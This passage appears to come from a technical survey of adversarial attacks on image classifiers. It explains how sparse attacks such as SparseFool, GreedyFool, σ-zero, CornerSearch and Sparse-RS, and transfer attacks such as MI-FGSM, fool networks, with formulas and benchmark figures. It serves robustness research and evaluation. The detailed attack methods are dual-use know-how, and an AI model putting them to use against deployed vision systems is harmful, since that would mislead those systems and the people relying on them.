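Here f_new and f_old are the model's scores for the new label and the original one. Each entry of w is the rate at which f_new − f_old changes as the corresponding entry of the image increases. The plane is the set of images x for which w·(x − x_B) = 0.

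The attack has to reach this plane with as few changes as possible. Minimising the number of changes is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Modas and colleagues instead minimise the ℓ1 size of the change, which is a convex problem. Doing so tends to concentrate the change on the entries with the largest weights.

Clipping a finished perturbation to the valid colour range can stop it from changing the label. In the two-entry example, the label flips once the score has risen by 6, and the smallest ℓ1 change that achieves this is (2, 0). If neither entry may change by more than 1.5, clipping gives (1.5, 0), which raises the score by only 4.5, so the label stays the same.

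SparseFool clips during the calculation. It moves the entry with the largest weight as far as needed to reach the plane, then clips it to its limit. If the image is still short of the plane, it moves the entry with the next largest weight. In the example, the first entry stops at 1.5 and contributes 4.5 of the 6 points. The second has a weight of 1, so it must move by 1.5 to contribute the rest. The answer is (1.5, 1.5), which changes two entries instead of the one needed without the limit.

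In dense attacks, clipping the final image to valid colours does little harm because few pixel values reach the edge of their range. To measure the effect in sparse attacks, Modas and colleagues ran an ℓ1 version of DeepFool against an ImageNet VGG-16. Without a colour limit, it fooled the network on almost every image and changed 0.037% of the pixels on average, or about 19. After clipping, it fooled the network on only 13% of images. Clipping inside DeepFool's loop didn't help.

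Even with exact handling of the limits, the smallest ℓ1 change may not change the fewest entries. Suppose the weights are 3 and 2, the score has to rise by 2, and the first entry can move by only 0.2 before reaching the edge of its range. SparseFool's rule ranks entries by weight, regardless of how far each can move, so it gives (0.2, 0.7), with an ℓ1 size of 0.9. Changing only the second entry, by 1, has a larger ℓ1 size but needs one change instead of two.

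Because a real boundary curves, an image that reaches the plane may keep its old label. SparseFool then runs DeepFool again from the new image, fits a new plane and repeats the calculation until the label changes. Increasing its one setting, λ, moves the target plane further past the boundary. At λ = 1, the plane goes through x_B, which gives the sparsest perturbations but more failures and more rounds. With larger values, SparseFool finishes sooner, sometimes in a single round, but changes more pixels.

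Modas and colleagues compared SparseFool with JSMA and with the one-pixel attack, a black-box search. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, SparseFool changed a median of 1.27% of the pixels, or 13 of 1,024, in 0.69 seconds. JSMA changed 3.91% in 8.73 seconds. The one-pixel attack changed 0.2%, about two pixels, but took 167 seconds, so they ran it on only 100 images. All three attacks fooled the network every time. SparseFool therefore changed far more pixels than necessary on this network, which Modas and colleagues attributed to the ℓ1 substitution and the flat approximation.

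SparseFool fooled four undefended ImageNet networks on every image, changing between 0.14% and 0.29% of the pixels and taking 5 to 10 seconds. As a control, setting the same number of randomly chosen entries to 0 or 255 fooled the networks on 10% to 18% of images, so the choice of pixels accounts for most of the effect. In animal pictures, the changes tended to cluster around the head, and some CIFAR-10 images that the network relabelled as deer had changes resembling antlers.

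### Adding pixels, then taking some away

*GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) chooses pixels using a new gradient at every step instead of the plane. The attack has two stages. The first starts with an empty mask and computes the gradient of a margin loss, which is the gap between the model's score for the correct label and its highest score for any other. It ranks the unselected pixels by the size of their gradients, lowers the ranking of those where a learned map predicts that a change would be easy to notice, and adds the top-ranked pixels to the mask. It then updates the colours of every pixel in the mask and repeats these steps until the label changes. When colours can change across their whole range, it adds one pixel per step.

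Some pixels chosen early become unnecessary once later ones are added. The second stage therefore takes the pixel with the smallest change, restores its original colour and rescales the remaining perturbation to several strengths. If the model still gives a wrong label at any of these strengths, the pixel keeps its original colour. Otherwise the attack reapplies the change and marks the pixel as necessary. This stage needs only forward passes and can test the different strengths in one batch.

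To see what each part contributed, Dong and colleagues attacked an ImageNet Inception-v3, changing each colour value by at most 10 levels. Without the visibility map, the first stage alone changed 537 pixels on average, and adding the second stage reduced this to 427. With the map, these averages rose to 607 and 552, because the map steers the attack away from some of the most effective pixels.

Dong and colleagues also tested the sign step that ordinary PGD uses. GreedyFool keeps the relative sizes of the gradient entries, and replacing the entries with their signs raised the first stage's average from 537 pixels to 1,149. They note that using the sign makes little difference to dense attacks. They explain this by the number of entries: a dense perturbation of the same image adds up small effects over 268,203 entries, so it can tolerate a poor direction, while a sparse one has about 1,600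 and depends more on each.

With the full colour range, GreedyFool needed a median of 27 pixels on Inception-v3 and took 5.3 seconds per image, compared with 80.5 pixels and 8.4 seconds for SparseFool. Within 100 pixels, GreedyFool fooled the network on 82.9% of images, PGD0 on 78.8% and SparseFool on 56.0%. PGD0 was the fastest, at 3.2 seconds per image for one choice of pixel limit.

### How σ-zero makes the count smooth

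GreedyFool adds pixels one at a time or in small groups. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025) can change every entry at once and then thins the perturbation out. It uses gradient descent, which cannot directly minimize a plain count of changed entries, because each entry's contribution to the count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the entry changes and has zero slope everywhere else.

σ-zero replaces the count with a smooth function:

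c(δ) = Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

Here δᵢ is the change to entry i, and σ is a small constant, set to 0.001 (not the sigmoid function in Sparse-PGD). An unchanged entry contributes 0. A change of 0.5 contributes 0.996 and a change of 0.1 contributes 0.909, but a change of 1/255 contributes only 0.015. A smaller σ brings the function closer to the true count of changed entries.

This function favours sparse perturbations because it pushes small changes towards zero much more strongly than large ones. Its slope for one entry is 2δσ/(δ² + σ)², which is about 20 at a change of 0.02 and 0.016 at a change of 0.5, a difference of more than a thousand times. An ℓ1 penalty pushes both towards zero with equal strength, so it also shrinks the large changes needed to change the label.

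The attack minimises the sum of two terms:

L(x + δ, y) + c(δ)/d

Dividing the count by d, the number of entries, scales it to between 0 and 1. L is 0 if the model labels the image incorrectly. Otherwise, L is 1 plus the margin between the correct label's score and the highest other score, so it is at least 1. Any successful perturbation therefore has a lower total loss than any unsuccessful one, however many entries it changes, and the attack needs no constant to balance the two terms.

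While the model classifies the image correctly, the gradient comes mainly from the margin and pushes the image towards a wrong label. Once the model misclassifies the image, L is flat and the gradient comes only from the count, so the attack starts shrinking the perturbation. If it shrinks the perturbation too far and the correct label returns, the gradient comes mainly from the margin again.

Before each step, σ-zero normalises the gradient by dividing it by its largest absolute entry, so that entry becomes 1 or −1. The step size starts at 1, the whole colour range, and falls along a cosine curve over the run. Without the normalisation, the steps that shrink the perturbation would be tiny, because the count term's slope on a CIFAR-10 image is at most about 20.5/3,072, or 0.007.

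**Zeroing small changes.** Gradient descent on the smooth count leaves many entries near zero but not exactly zero, and each still counts as a change. After every step, σ-zero therefore sets all changes smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises by 0.01 times the step size if the current image fools the model, and falls by the same amount if it doesn't. The attack keeps the sparsest successful perturbation found so far.

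The four-pixel example in which PGD0 got stuck shows how this differs from a fixed pixel limit. The perturbation was (0.5, 0, 0, 0) and the gradient was (0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0). Dividing the gradient by its largest entry gives (0.25, 1, 0.5, 0), and a step of size 1, leaving out the count term, changes the perturbation to (0.75, 1, 0.5, 0). All three nonzero changes are above the threshold, so the attack can change pixel B immediately without dropping A. It may now be changing more pixels than it needs, and later steps must remove the extra ones. In one run that Cinà and colleagues illustrate, an early perturbation changed 2,813 entries of a picture of a frog without altering the label. A later one changed 1,381 entries and produced the label "chameleon", and the final one produced the same label by changing 52.

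An ablation in the earlier preprint, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), tests most of these parts. On one CIFAR-10 network, the full attack needed a median of 32 entries. Without normalisation it needed 65, and with neither normalisation nor an adaptive threshold it needed 505. With no threshold, it changed more than 3,000 of the 3,072 entries. Fixing the threshold at its starting value while keeping normalisation left the median at 32, so adapting the threshold added little when normalisation was used. Every version kept the smooth count, so the ablation doesn't show how much that formula contributes to the attack's strength.

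The exact settings matter little. When Cinà and colleagues varied σ from 0.1 down to 10⁻⁷ and the starting threshold from 0 to 0.5, the median number of changed entries stayed between 12 and 14 on a CIFAR-10 network and between 5 and 7 on an ImageNet network.

### Results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

σ-zero counts colour-channel entries, whereas SparseFool, GreedyFool and Sparse-PGD count pixels. A perturbation of 24 entries may touch 24 pixels or as few as 8. The conversion works in one direction only. Success within 24 entries guarantees success within 24 pixels, but 24 pixels allow up to 72 changed entries.

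Cinà and colleagues ran the attacks for 1,000 iterations on an A100 graphics card, using the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and 1,000 ImageNet images. The table compares σ-zero with three of the other attacks. FMN is a fast gradient attack that works with several measures of perturbation size. BBadv starts from an image the model already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. VFGA adds random noise to selected entries of the image. The MNIST network was adversarially trained, the CIFAR-10 network was trained to resist ℓ1 attacks, and the ImageNet ResNet-18 had no defence.

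| Dataset and attack | Success within 24 entries | Median entries changed | Seconds per image | Memory, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, σ-zero | 83.8% | 16 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| MNIST, BBadv | 67.1% | 19 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| MNIST, FMN | 35.9% | 29 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| MNIST, VFGA | 43.6% | 27 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, σ-zero | 38.6% | 32 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, BBadv | 36.5% | 34 | 5.28 | 0.64 |
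| CIFAR-10, FMN | 27.5% | 52 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, VFGA | 28.5% | 51 | 0.32 | 4.44 |
| ImageNet, σ-zero | 82.6% | 5 | 1.18 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, BBadv | 77.5% | 7 | 231.67 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet, FMN | 62.6% | 12 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet, VFGA | 57.9% | 14 | 1.22 | over 40 |

BBadv finds perturbations nearly as small as σ-zero's. On ImageNet, both used about 2,000 passes through the network, but BBadv took about 200 times as long because of its calculations between passes. VFGA ran out of memory on ImageNet, so its time there was measured with smaller batches.

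σ-zero's advantage in size depends on a long run. When Cinà and colleagues cut the attacks to 100 iterations, σ-zero still fooled every model on every image, but its median on the CIFAR-10 network in the table rose from 32 entries to 43, while BBadv's rose from 34 to 37. BBadv had the smaller median on five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks in that shorter test and σ-zero on four. σ-zero was still about ten times as fast on the network in the table, at 0.04 seconds per image against 0.40. FMN suffered most, succeeding on only 43.9% of images there.

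SparseFool's poor result in this comparison is hard to believe. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded on 56.6% of images and changed a median of 3,072 entries, which is every entry in the image. Modas and colleagues had reported complete success on undefended CIFAR-10 networks by changing about 1% of the pixels, and Dong and colleagues also got complete success with the official code. The poor result seems more likely to come from a fault in the implementation or its settings than from the method itself.

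The ImageNet medians need care too, because Cinà and colleagues count an image that the model already mislabels as a success with zero changes. On two of their six ImageNet models, every attack has a median of 0, so those models must have mislabelled at least half of the unaltered images. A third model has a clean accuracy of about 63% and a median of 3 entries under σ-zero. Since about 37% of its images count as zero changes, the median falls only around the 20th percentile of the images it labelled correctly, and a typical one of those needs more than three entries changed.

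### Against attacks with a fixed limit

Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with attacks that take a limit on the number of changed entries in advance. They stopped σ-zero as soon as it found a perturbation within the limit and discarded any larger perturbation. They allowed the gradient attacks 1,000 iterations and Sparse-RS 2,000, because Sparse-RS needs no backward passes. The table gives success rates for two CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 24 entries and for an ImageNet vision transformer with a limit of 100. Cinà and colleagues did not run PGD0 on ImageNet because of the computation it requires.

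| Attack | CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 | ImageNet, trained against ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 38.2% | 23.0% | – |
| Sparse-RS | 72.5% | 30.9% | 45.9% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 66.4% | 31.8% | 66.3% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 66.3% | 36.2% | 66.0% |
| σ-zero | 77.1% | 38.7% | 78.8% |

By their count, σ-zero was the strongest attack in 17 of 18 configurations, and the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD narrowly beat it in the other. That slightly overstates σ-zero's record, since Sparse-RS reached 98.9% on one MNIST network at 24 entries, where σ-zero reached 98.1%. Longer runs can also change the order. On the first CIFAR-10 network in the table, Sparse-RS succeeded on 82.9% of images after 10,000 iterations, and σ-zero on 80.9% after 5,000. σ-zero's lead held up better on ImageNet, where it succeeded on 77.3% of images on the transformer after 5,000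 iterations, and the best of the other attacks on 66.2%.

These limits are tight for Sparse-PGD, which Zhong and Liu designed for whole pixels and tested at 20 pixels, or up to 60 entries, with 10,000 iterations. The comparison is good evidence that σ-zero does well when every colour entry counts separately, but weaker evidence about how the attacks rank under a pixel limit. AttackBench also ranked σ-zero first among attacks that minimise the number of changed entries, with a result close to the best from all the attacks combined. Several researchers worked on both projects, so the test is not fully independent.

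### From smallest changes to robust accuracy

The median from a minimum-size attack shows how many changes a typical image needs. Testing against a particular threat requires the robust accuracy at a limit of k changes, which is hard to estimate from the median unless k is close to it.

One run of a minimum-size attack gives robust accuracy at every limit k on the number of changes. Suppose the attack finds that five images need 0, 4, 9, 30 and 60 changes. At k = 3, four of the five need more changes than the limit allows, so robust accuracy is 80%. It falls to 40% at k = 10, 20% at k = 50 and zero at k = 60. If the attack fails on an image, the number of changes it needs is unknown, so the image counts as robust at every limit.

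Applied to σ-zero's results on two CIFAR-10 networks, this conversion shows how a median can mislead.

| Network | Median entries changed | Robust accuracy at 24 entries | Robust accuracy at 50 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 11 | 23.5% | 4.6% |
| Trained against ℓ2 attacks | 12 | 18.6% | 0.9% |

The network trained against ℓ2 attacks has a slightly higher median, but the other network keeps more of its accuracy at both limits. More of the other network's images need an unusually large number of changes, which the median does not reflect.

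Robust accuracy here is 100% minus the success rate, because σ-zero's figures include images the model already got wrong. Where a paper leaves those images out, robust accuracy is the share of the remaining images that survive the attack, multiplied by clean accuracy. If a paper leaves failed attacks out of the average perturbation size, an attack that succeeds only on easy images can have a misleadingly low average.

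Finding the fewest pixels with a fixed-limit attack takes repeated runs, about seven for limits from 1 to 100 if the tester halves the range each time. The attack may also fail with a limit of 30 pixels after succeeding with 25, even though the perturbation it found at 25 is still allowed, so the tester has to save earlier successful perturbations.

A fixed-limit attack can use its whole run to search at one k, and it occasionally finds perturbations that a minimum-size attack misses, as Sparse-PGD did on one of the CIFAR-10 networks. If results from both attacks are available for the same model and measured in the same unit, the tester can keep the smallest successful perturbation that either attack found for each image and calculate the curve from those.

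## Sparse attacks that only query the model: one-pixel search, CornerSearch and Sparse-RS

Most of the sparse attacks described so far need the model's gradients. An attacker who can only query the model has to search for pixels to change, and there are more than 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose 50 pixels from a 224×224 image. The search can still succeed because the attacker needs only one set that works, and there are usually many. Attackers also narrow the search by setting each colour channel of a changed pixel to 0 or 1, which leaves eight possible colours, the corners of the colour cube.

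*Sparse-RS* includes a calculation that shows how much it helps to accept any good set instead of the best one. It assumes a linear model and an image with d black-or-white pixels. The attack holds k pixels, swaps one at random per query and keeps the swap if the score improves. If i of its pixels are already among the m most useful, the next swap adds another with probability (k − i)/k × (m − i)/(d − k). Adding up the expected waits gives:

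E[queries] = k(d − k) · Σ 1/((k − i)(m − i)), for i from 0 to k − 1

With 50,176 pixels and k = 50, finding exactly the best 50 takes about 4.1 million queries on average. Finding any 50 of the best 5,000 takes about 2,300 queries, far fewer than the 50,176 needed to test every pixel once.

Single-pixel effects are nearly additive, even though deep networks aren't linear. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the effect of swapping one pixel for another closely matched the sum of the effects of adding one and removing the other, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00.

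### Scores and labels

The one-pixel attack, CornerSearch and Sparse-RS all need the model's score for each label. The attacker uses these scores to calculate the margin between the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label. If a change lowers the margin from 2.0 to 1.8, the attacker knows it helped, even though the predicted label is the same.

An attacker who sees only the label gets no such signal. They can start from an image that the model already gets wrong and restore original pixels while the label stays wrong. *RLGPA* (2026) describes a sparse attack of this kind and treats comparing its query count with those of score-based attacks as unfair. *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, 2022) presents another label-only attack, SparseEvo, which needs significantly fewer queries than the older Pointwise Attack.

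### The one-pixel attack

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed a single pixel, which they found by differential evolution. This method keeps a population of candidate solutions and combines them to make new ones. Here each candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 random candidates and makes 400 new ones in each round:

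new candidate = a + 0.5 · (b − c)

Here a, b and c are existing candidates chosen at random. (Su and colleagues print a plus sign inside the brackets, but they describe the formula as the usual one, which has a minus.) While the candidates are far apart, b − c is large and the search takes large steps. The steps shrink as the candidates gather around a promising pixel. A new candidate replaces its parent only if it gives a higher probability for a chosen wrong label or, on ImageNet, a lower probability for the correct one. The search runs for at most 100 rounds, or about 40,000 queries.

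The attack's best-known success rates come from Kaggle's version of the CIFAR-10 test set of 32×32 images, where it fooled three networks on 68.7%, 72.9% and 63.5% of images. Many images in that version have extra blurring, rotation or bad pixels, and the experiment included images that the networks already mislabelled. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, using only correctly labelled images, the rates were 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4%. The attack also fooled AlexNet, an early deep network, on 16.0% of 150 ImageNet images resized to 227×227. The search allows about 40,000 queries, too few to test each of an image's 51,529 pixels even once.

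Random single-pixel changes also fooled the three networks on 49.7%, 41.7% and 15.6% of the Kaggle images. Evolutionary search clearly helped most on the third network, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because Su and colleagues describe 100 random tries per image and also say that both methods used 80,000 evaluations.

### CornerSearch

CornerSearch, by Croce and Hein, tests every pixel separately before combining changes. For each pixel, it submits eight images, each with that pixel set to a different corner of the colour cube, which takes 8,192 queries on a CIFAR-10 image. If none of these images changes the predicted label, the attack ranks the pixel changes separately for each wrong label, by how far they moved the scores towards it. It also makes one ranking for movement towards any wrong label.

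The attack then combines changes drawn at random from the top N of a ranking. It draws the change in position i with probability:

P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1)/N²

With N = 100, the top-ranked change has a 1.99% chance of being picked on each draw and the hundredth has a 0.01% chance. CornerSearch tries pairs first and then larger combinations, until the label changes or it reaches a pixel limit. It doesn't use the results of earlier combinations to choose new ones, so it can't get stuck on a poor early choice and can submit large batches at once. But it relies on pixels that work well alone also working well together.

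On a CIFAR-10 network, CornerSearch changed a median of 2 pixels and succeeded on 99.6% of images, while SparseFool needed a median of 12. On Restricted ImageNet, CornerSearch changed a median of 50 pixels and SparseFool 101, but CornerSearch succeeded on 93.3% of images and SparseFool on all of them. SparseFool, which had access to gradients, ran about 55 times faster in that comparison. CornerSearch is slow on large images because testing eight colours for each of 50,176 pixels takes 401,408 queries before it tries any combination of pixel changes.

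### How Sparse-RS works

Sparse-RS skips the separate test of every pixel. It starts with k random pixels and gives each a random corner colour, so it uses the whole pixel limit from the first query. Each later query tests one swap:

1. The attack restores the original colours of some of the k pixels, chosen at random.
2. It picks the same number of new pixels at random and gives them random corner colours.
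3. It submits the image and keeps the swap only if the loss falls. For untargeted attacks, the loss is the margin, so a value below zero means that the model gives a wrong label.

Pixels that stay in the set keep their colours. The attack swaps fewer pixels as the run proceeds, much as many gradient attacks reduce their step size. In the ImageNet experiments with k = 50 and 10,000 queries, it swaps seven or eight pixels at first, four from query 50, two from query 1,000 and one from query 4,000. The large early swaps explore different sets before the smaller ones refine a set that is already good.

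Sparse-RS avoids the problem that makes PGD0 freeze because it can replace any pixel with any other in one query. Every image it tests is within the pixel limit, so it needs no projection. But most swaps are wasted. On a 224×224 image, a full run tries roughly 15,000 replacement pixels, so it never tests most of the image.

### Success rates and query counts on ImageNet

*Sparse-RS* compares its attack with other query attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, with a limit of 10,000 queries. Two of these are versions of PGD0 and JSMA that estimate the gradient from queries. They add a small random pattern to the image in one query, subtract it in another, and use the difference in loss to estimate the slope in that direction. The third, ADMM, finds a successful perturbation and then reduces the number of changed pixels. Success rates cover only images that the network classified correctly before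 the attack.

| Attack | Success, 50 pixels | Mean queries | Median queries | Success, 150 pixels | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 8.8% | 9,232 | 10,000 | 14.2% | 8,699 | 10,000 |
| JSMA, estimated gradient | 29.0% | 7,509 | 10,000 | 49.4% | 5,617 | 10,000 |
| PGD0, estimated gradient | 38.0% | 6,458 | 10,000 | 59.4% | 4,263 | 240 |
| Sparse-RS | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 | 100% | 359 | 49 |

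The average query counts include failed attacks, which use all 10,000 queries. At 50 pixels, Sparse-RS failed on 5.4% of images, and these failures contribute about 540 queries to its mean of 1,176. For the images it did fool, the mean was about 670.

Making the model give one particular wrong label is much harder. With 150 pixels and up to 100,000 queries, Sparse-RS succeeded on 95.6% of images, but its median query count rose to 6,960. PGD0 succeeded on 1.4% with estimated gradients, and on 67.8% with true gradients and 5,000 steps.

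Sparse-RS also beat the white-box attacks in the untargeted test. On the same ResNet-50 with a limit of 50 pixels, the error rate under attack, including images the network already got wrong, was 95.8% for Sparse-RS and 81.2% for PGD0 with true gradients. CornerSearch reached 72.0% even with 600,000 queries, though it was tested on only 100 images. PGD0 ran for 2,000 steps, which takes about as much computation as 6,000 queries, so its maximum budget was somewhat smaller than Sparse-RS's.

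PGD0 did much better here, leaving 18.8% robust accuracy. In the retest in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, it left an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 with 48.2% at the same pixel limit. The experiments differ in several ways, including the step size, which was about 7,526 in *Sparse-RS*, 16 times as large as in the retest. Some of PGD0's weakness on large images may therefore come from poor tuning.

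The claim that Sparse-RS beats every white-box attack predates Sparse-PGD and no longer holds. In the retest on the undefended ResNet-50, Sparse-RS was the stronger attack at a limit of 20 pixels, where it reduced robust accuracy to 20.0%, compared with 23.9% for the projected version of Sparse-PGD. At 100 pixels, Sparse-PGD was stronger, reducing robust accuracy to 0.3%, compared with 1.7% for Sparse-RS.

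Gradients help more when the changed pixels form a patch than when they are scattered. *Sparse-RS* compares its patch attack, Patch-RS, with the white-box attack LOAP, which uses PGD to choose the patch's colours. With a 20×20 patch on a VGG network, LOAP succeeded on 98.3% of images and Patch-RS on 87.8% within 10,000 queries. For targeted attacks with a 40×40 patch, LOAP succeeded on 99.4% and Patch-RS on 72.7%, even though Patch-RS had 50,000 queries. When a patch's position is fixed, PGD only has to choose its colours, which fits the earlier explanation of why PGD struggles with scattered pixels.

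### Newer query attacks

Several later papers claim to improve on Sparse-RS. *Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation* (Williams, 2023) uses an evolutionary search and reports higher success rates and fewer changed pixels with a low query budget. *BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) also uses scores to search for sparse perturbations. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) calls BruSLeAttack the state of the art for this kind of attack and tests it on ImageNet with limits of 100 and 300 pixels, which are looser than the 50-pixel limit above.

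Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe their attack, *GreedyPixel*, as state of the art. It queries the victim model but also uses a surrogate, whose gradients decide the order in which it visits the pixels. At each pixel, it tries all eight combinations of extreme channel values on the victim and keeps the best. One pass over every pixel takes 8,192 queries on CIFAR-10 and would take 401,408 on a 224×224 image, the same number as the first stage of CornerSearch. Unlike CornerSearch, GreedyPixel keeps its earlier changes in place when it tests each pixel.

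GreedyPixel did poorly in the 2026 retest, which gave each attack 10,000 iterations or queries. The table gives robust accuracy on undefended models, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. GRS, the retest's own attack, also uses the victim model's gradients.

| Model and pixel limit | GreedyPixel | Sparse-RS | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 pixels | 61.1% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 pixels | 36.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
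| ImageNet, 50 pixels | 42.2% | 5.3% | 3.3% |

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* points out that GreedyPixel orders pixels using the clean image and never revises that order. This could be a serious handicap under a tight pixel limit, because the best pixels may change as the attack alters the image. Sparse-RS was the strongest attack in the retest that doesn't use the victim's gradients, six years after its publication. The retest did not include BruSLeAttack or Williams's attack, so it doesn't show whether either is better. GRS was slightly stronger than Sparse-RS in two of the three settings, but its 10,000 steps take about three times as much computation as 10,000 queries.

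### What a query costs compared with a PGD step

If a backward pass again counts as two forward passes, one PGD step takes as much compute as three queries. The table converts the budgets above using this ratio.

| Attack and setting | Queries | Equivalent PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel attack, mean on AlexNet | 25,600 | 8,533 |
| CornerSearch, ImageNet budget | 600,000 | 200,000 |
| Sparse-RS, ImageNet budget | 10,000 | 3,333 |
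| Sparse-RS, median on ResNet-50, 50 pixels | 150 | 50 |

Sparse-RS can therefore need little compute on an undefended model, with a median comparable to that of a short PGD run. But it uses its whole query budget on every image it fails to fool, so it needs much more compute when a model is hard to attack.

The retest also compared how often gradient-guided swaps and Sparse-RS's random swaps lowered the margin on nine defended CIFAR-10 networks. Gradient-guided swaps did so 2.9 to 10.8 times as often before step 100, and 2.1 to 4.6 times as often before step 1,000. Since a gradient-guided step takes three times as much compute, the gradient is usually worth using early in a run, but the case for it is weaker later. These ratios don't measure how much each swap lowered the margin.

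For some models, gradients take so much computation that queries are the practical choice even for a tester with full access. ABS, a classifier for handwritten digits, runs 50 steps of gradient descent from each of 1,000 starting points to make a single prediction. *Sparse-RS* attacked it with a limit of 12 pixels, using 10,000 queries and five restarts, and raised its error rate to 55%. CornerSearch reached 29% with 50,000 queries.

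Duwe (2026), in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks*, notes that the operator of a queried model might also notice heavy use and cut off the attacker's access. PGD avoids this risk because it runs on the attacker's own copy of the model. A strict limit on queries would make targeted attacks much harder, but untargeted Sparse-RS, which can cause any wrong label, fooled the undefended ResNet-50 on half of the images within 150 queries each.

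The operator can also make the scores less informative. *Random Logit Scaling* proposes multiplying all the scores the model returns by the same random positive number. This leaves the top label unchanged but changes the margin, so an attacker can't easily tell whether the last swap helped. In the paper's tests against BruSLeAttack, this defence worked better than other randomised defences.

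## Making dense attacks transfer to other models: from I-FGSM to momentum and input transformations

PGD is not well suited to transfer attacks. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues described earlier, its close relative I-FGSM transferred to VGG-16 less often than the cruder one-step FGSM. Most dense transfer attacks keep PGD's sign step and ℓ∞ limit but change the gradient used in the step.

### Why an iterated attack fits its surrogate too closely

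Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attribute I-FGSM's poor transfer to overfitting. Networks trained for the same task have similar decision boundaries around an image, but each also has unusual regions where it alone gives a wrong label. I-FGSM always takes the locally best step on the surrogate, so it easily ends up in one of these regions. The problem resembles training a model on too little data, with the surrogate as the training data and the victim as the test data.

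One experiment used four undefended ImageNet networks, each in turn as the surrogate with the other three as victims, and 1,000 pictures that the networks labelled correctly. FGSM transferred better than ten-step I-FGSM in 10 of the 12 pairings. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and Inception v4 as the victim, for example, FGSM fooled the victim on 28.2% of pictures and I-FGSM on 22.8%, although I-FGSM fooled the surrogate on every picture and FGSM on only 72.3%.

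I-FGSM transfers worse when it runs for more steps. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured its transfer from a ResNet-50 to Inception v3. The success rate peaked at 37.1% at step 2 and had fallen to 15.5% by step 20.

If overfitting is the cause, iterating should hurt transfer less when the attack has to fool several surrogates at once, since a pocket in one network is unlikely to exist in the others. Dong and colleagues found this when they attacked three of the four networks together and tested on the fourth. I-FGSM beat FGSM in all four cases, by 7.6 to 26.4 percentage points.

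### The MI-FGSM update

Their own attack, MI-FGSM, adds momentum. It replaces the current gradient with a running sum of all the gradients so far:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

The sum g starts at zero. Raw gradients vary a lot in size during a run, so the attack divides each one by the sum of the absolute values of its entries before adding it to g. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old sum carries over. With μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM, and with μ = 1 every past gradient counts equally. The step size α is ε/T, the perturbation limit divided by the number of steps.

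Suppose one entry of a picture has normalised gradients of +0.3, −0.2, +0.3 and −0.2 over four steps. Real values are far smaller, but only the sign of the sum matters. With μ = 1 and a limit of 16 levels, each step moves the entry by 4 levels.

| Step | Gradient | Total change, I-FGSM | Running sum | Total change, MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | 4 | 0.3 | 4 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 8 |
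| 3 | +0.3 | 4 | 0.4 | 12 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 16 |

I-FGSM reverses at every step and ends where it started. MI-FGSM keeps going up because its running sum stays positive. At μ = 0.5, however, the sums would be 0.3, −0.05, 0.275 and −0.06, so MI-FGSM would also reverse at every step. Dong and colleagues varied μ from 0 to 2 and found that transfer peaked at about μ = 1.

MI-FGSM transferred better than both older attacks in all 12 pairings and still fooled the surrogate at least 98.5% of the time. It succeeded on 48.8% of pictures when transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4, more than double I-FGSM's rate. Its successive updates also pointed in more similar directions than I-FGSM's, which is consistent with momentum smoothing out reversals like those in the table.

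But momentum also makes the perturbation larger. With steps of ε/T, an entry reaches the limit only if every step is in the same direction. In the table, I-FGSM used none of its 16 levels, while MI-FGSM used them all. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a larger ℓ2 size may help transfer. Size may also explain part of FGSM's lead over I-FGSM, since FGSM moves nearly every entry by the full limit. Dong and colleagues' tests under an ℓ2 limit don't separate the effect of size from momentum's other effects, because each step still has a fixed length and an attack that rarely reverses direction ends up further from the original image.

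This matters for comparisons with PGD because these experiments use I-FGSM instead. Unlike I-FGSM, PGD starts from a random point, and its step size need not be ε/T. With larger steps, it can reach the limit even after several reversals. I-FGSM's results are therefore only a rough guide to how well PGD would transfer.

Momentum doesn't fully solve the problem of long runs either. Dong and colleagues found that MI-FGSM's transfer held up over 1 to 10 steps, but Tao and colleagues found that it got worse with more steps, which they attribute to the sign function. Since sign(g) equals g/|g|, a sign step is an ordinary gradient step with a separate step size of α/|g| for each entry. As the attack nears a peak and an entry's gradient shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001, its step size grows from 10α to 1,000α, and the attack keeps overshooting the peak.

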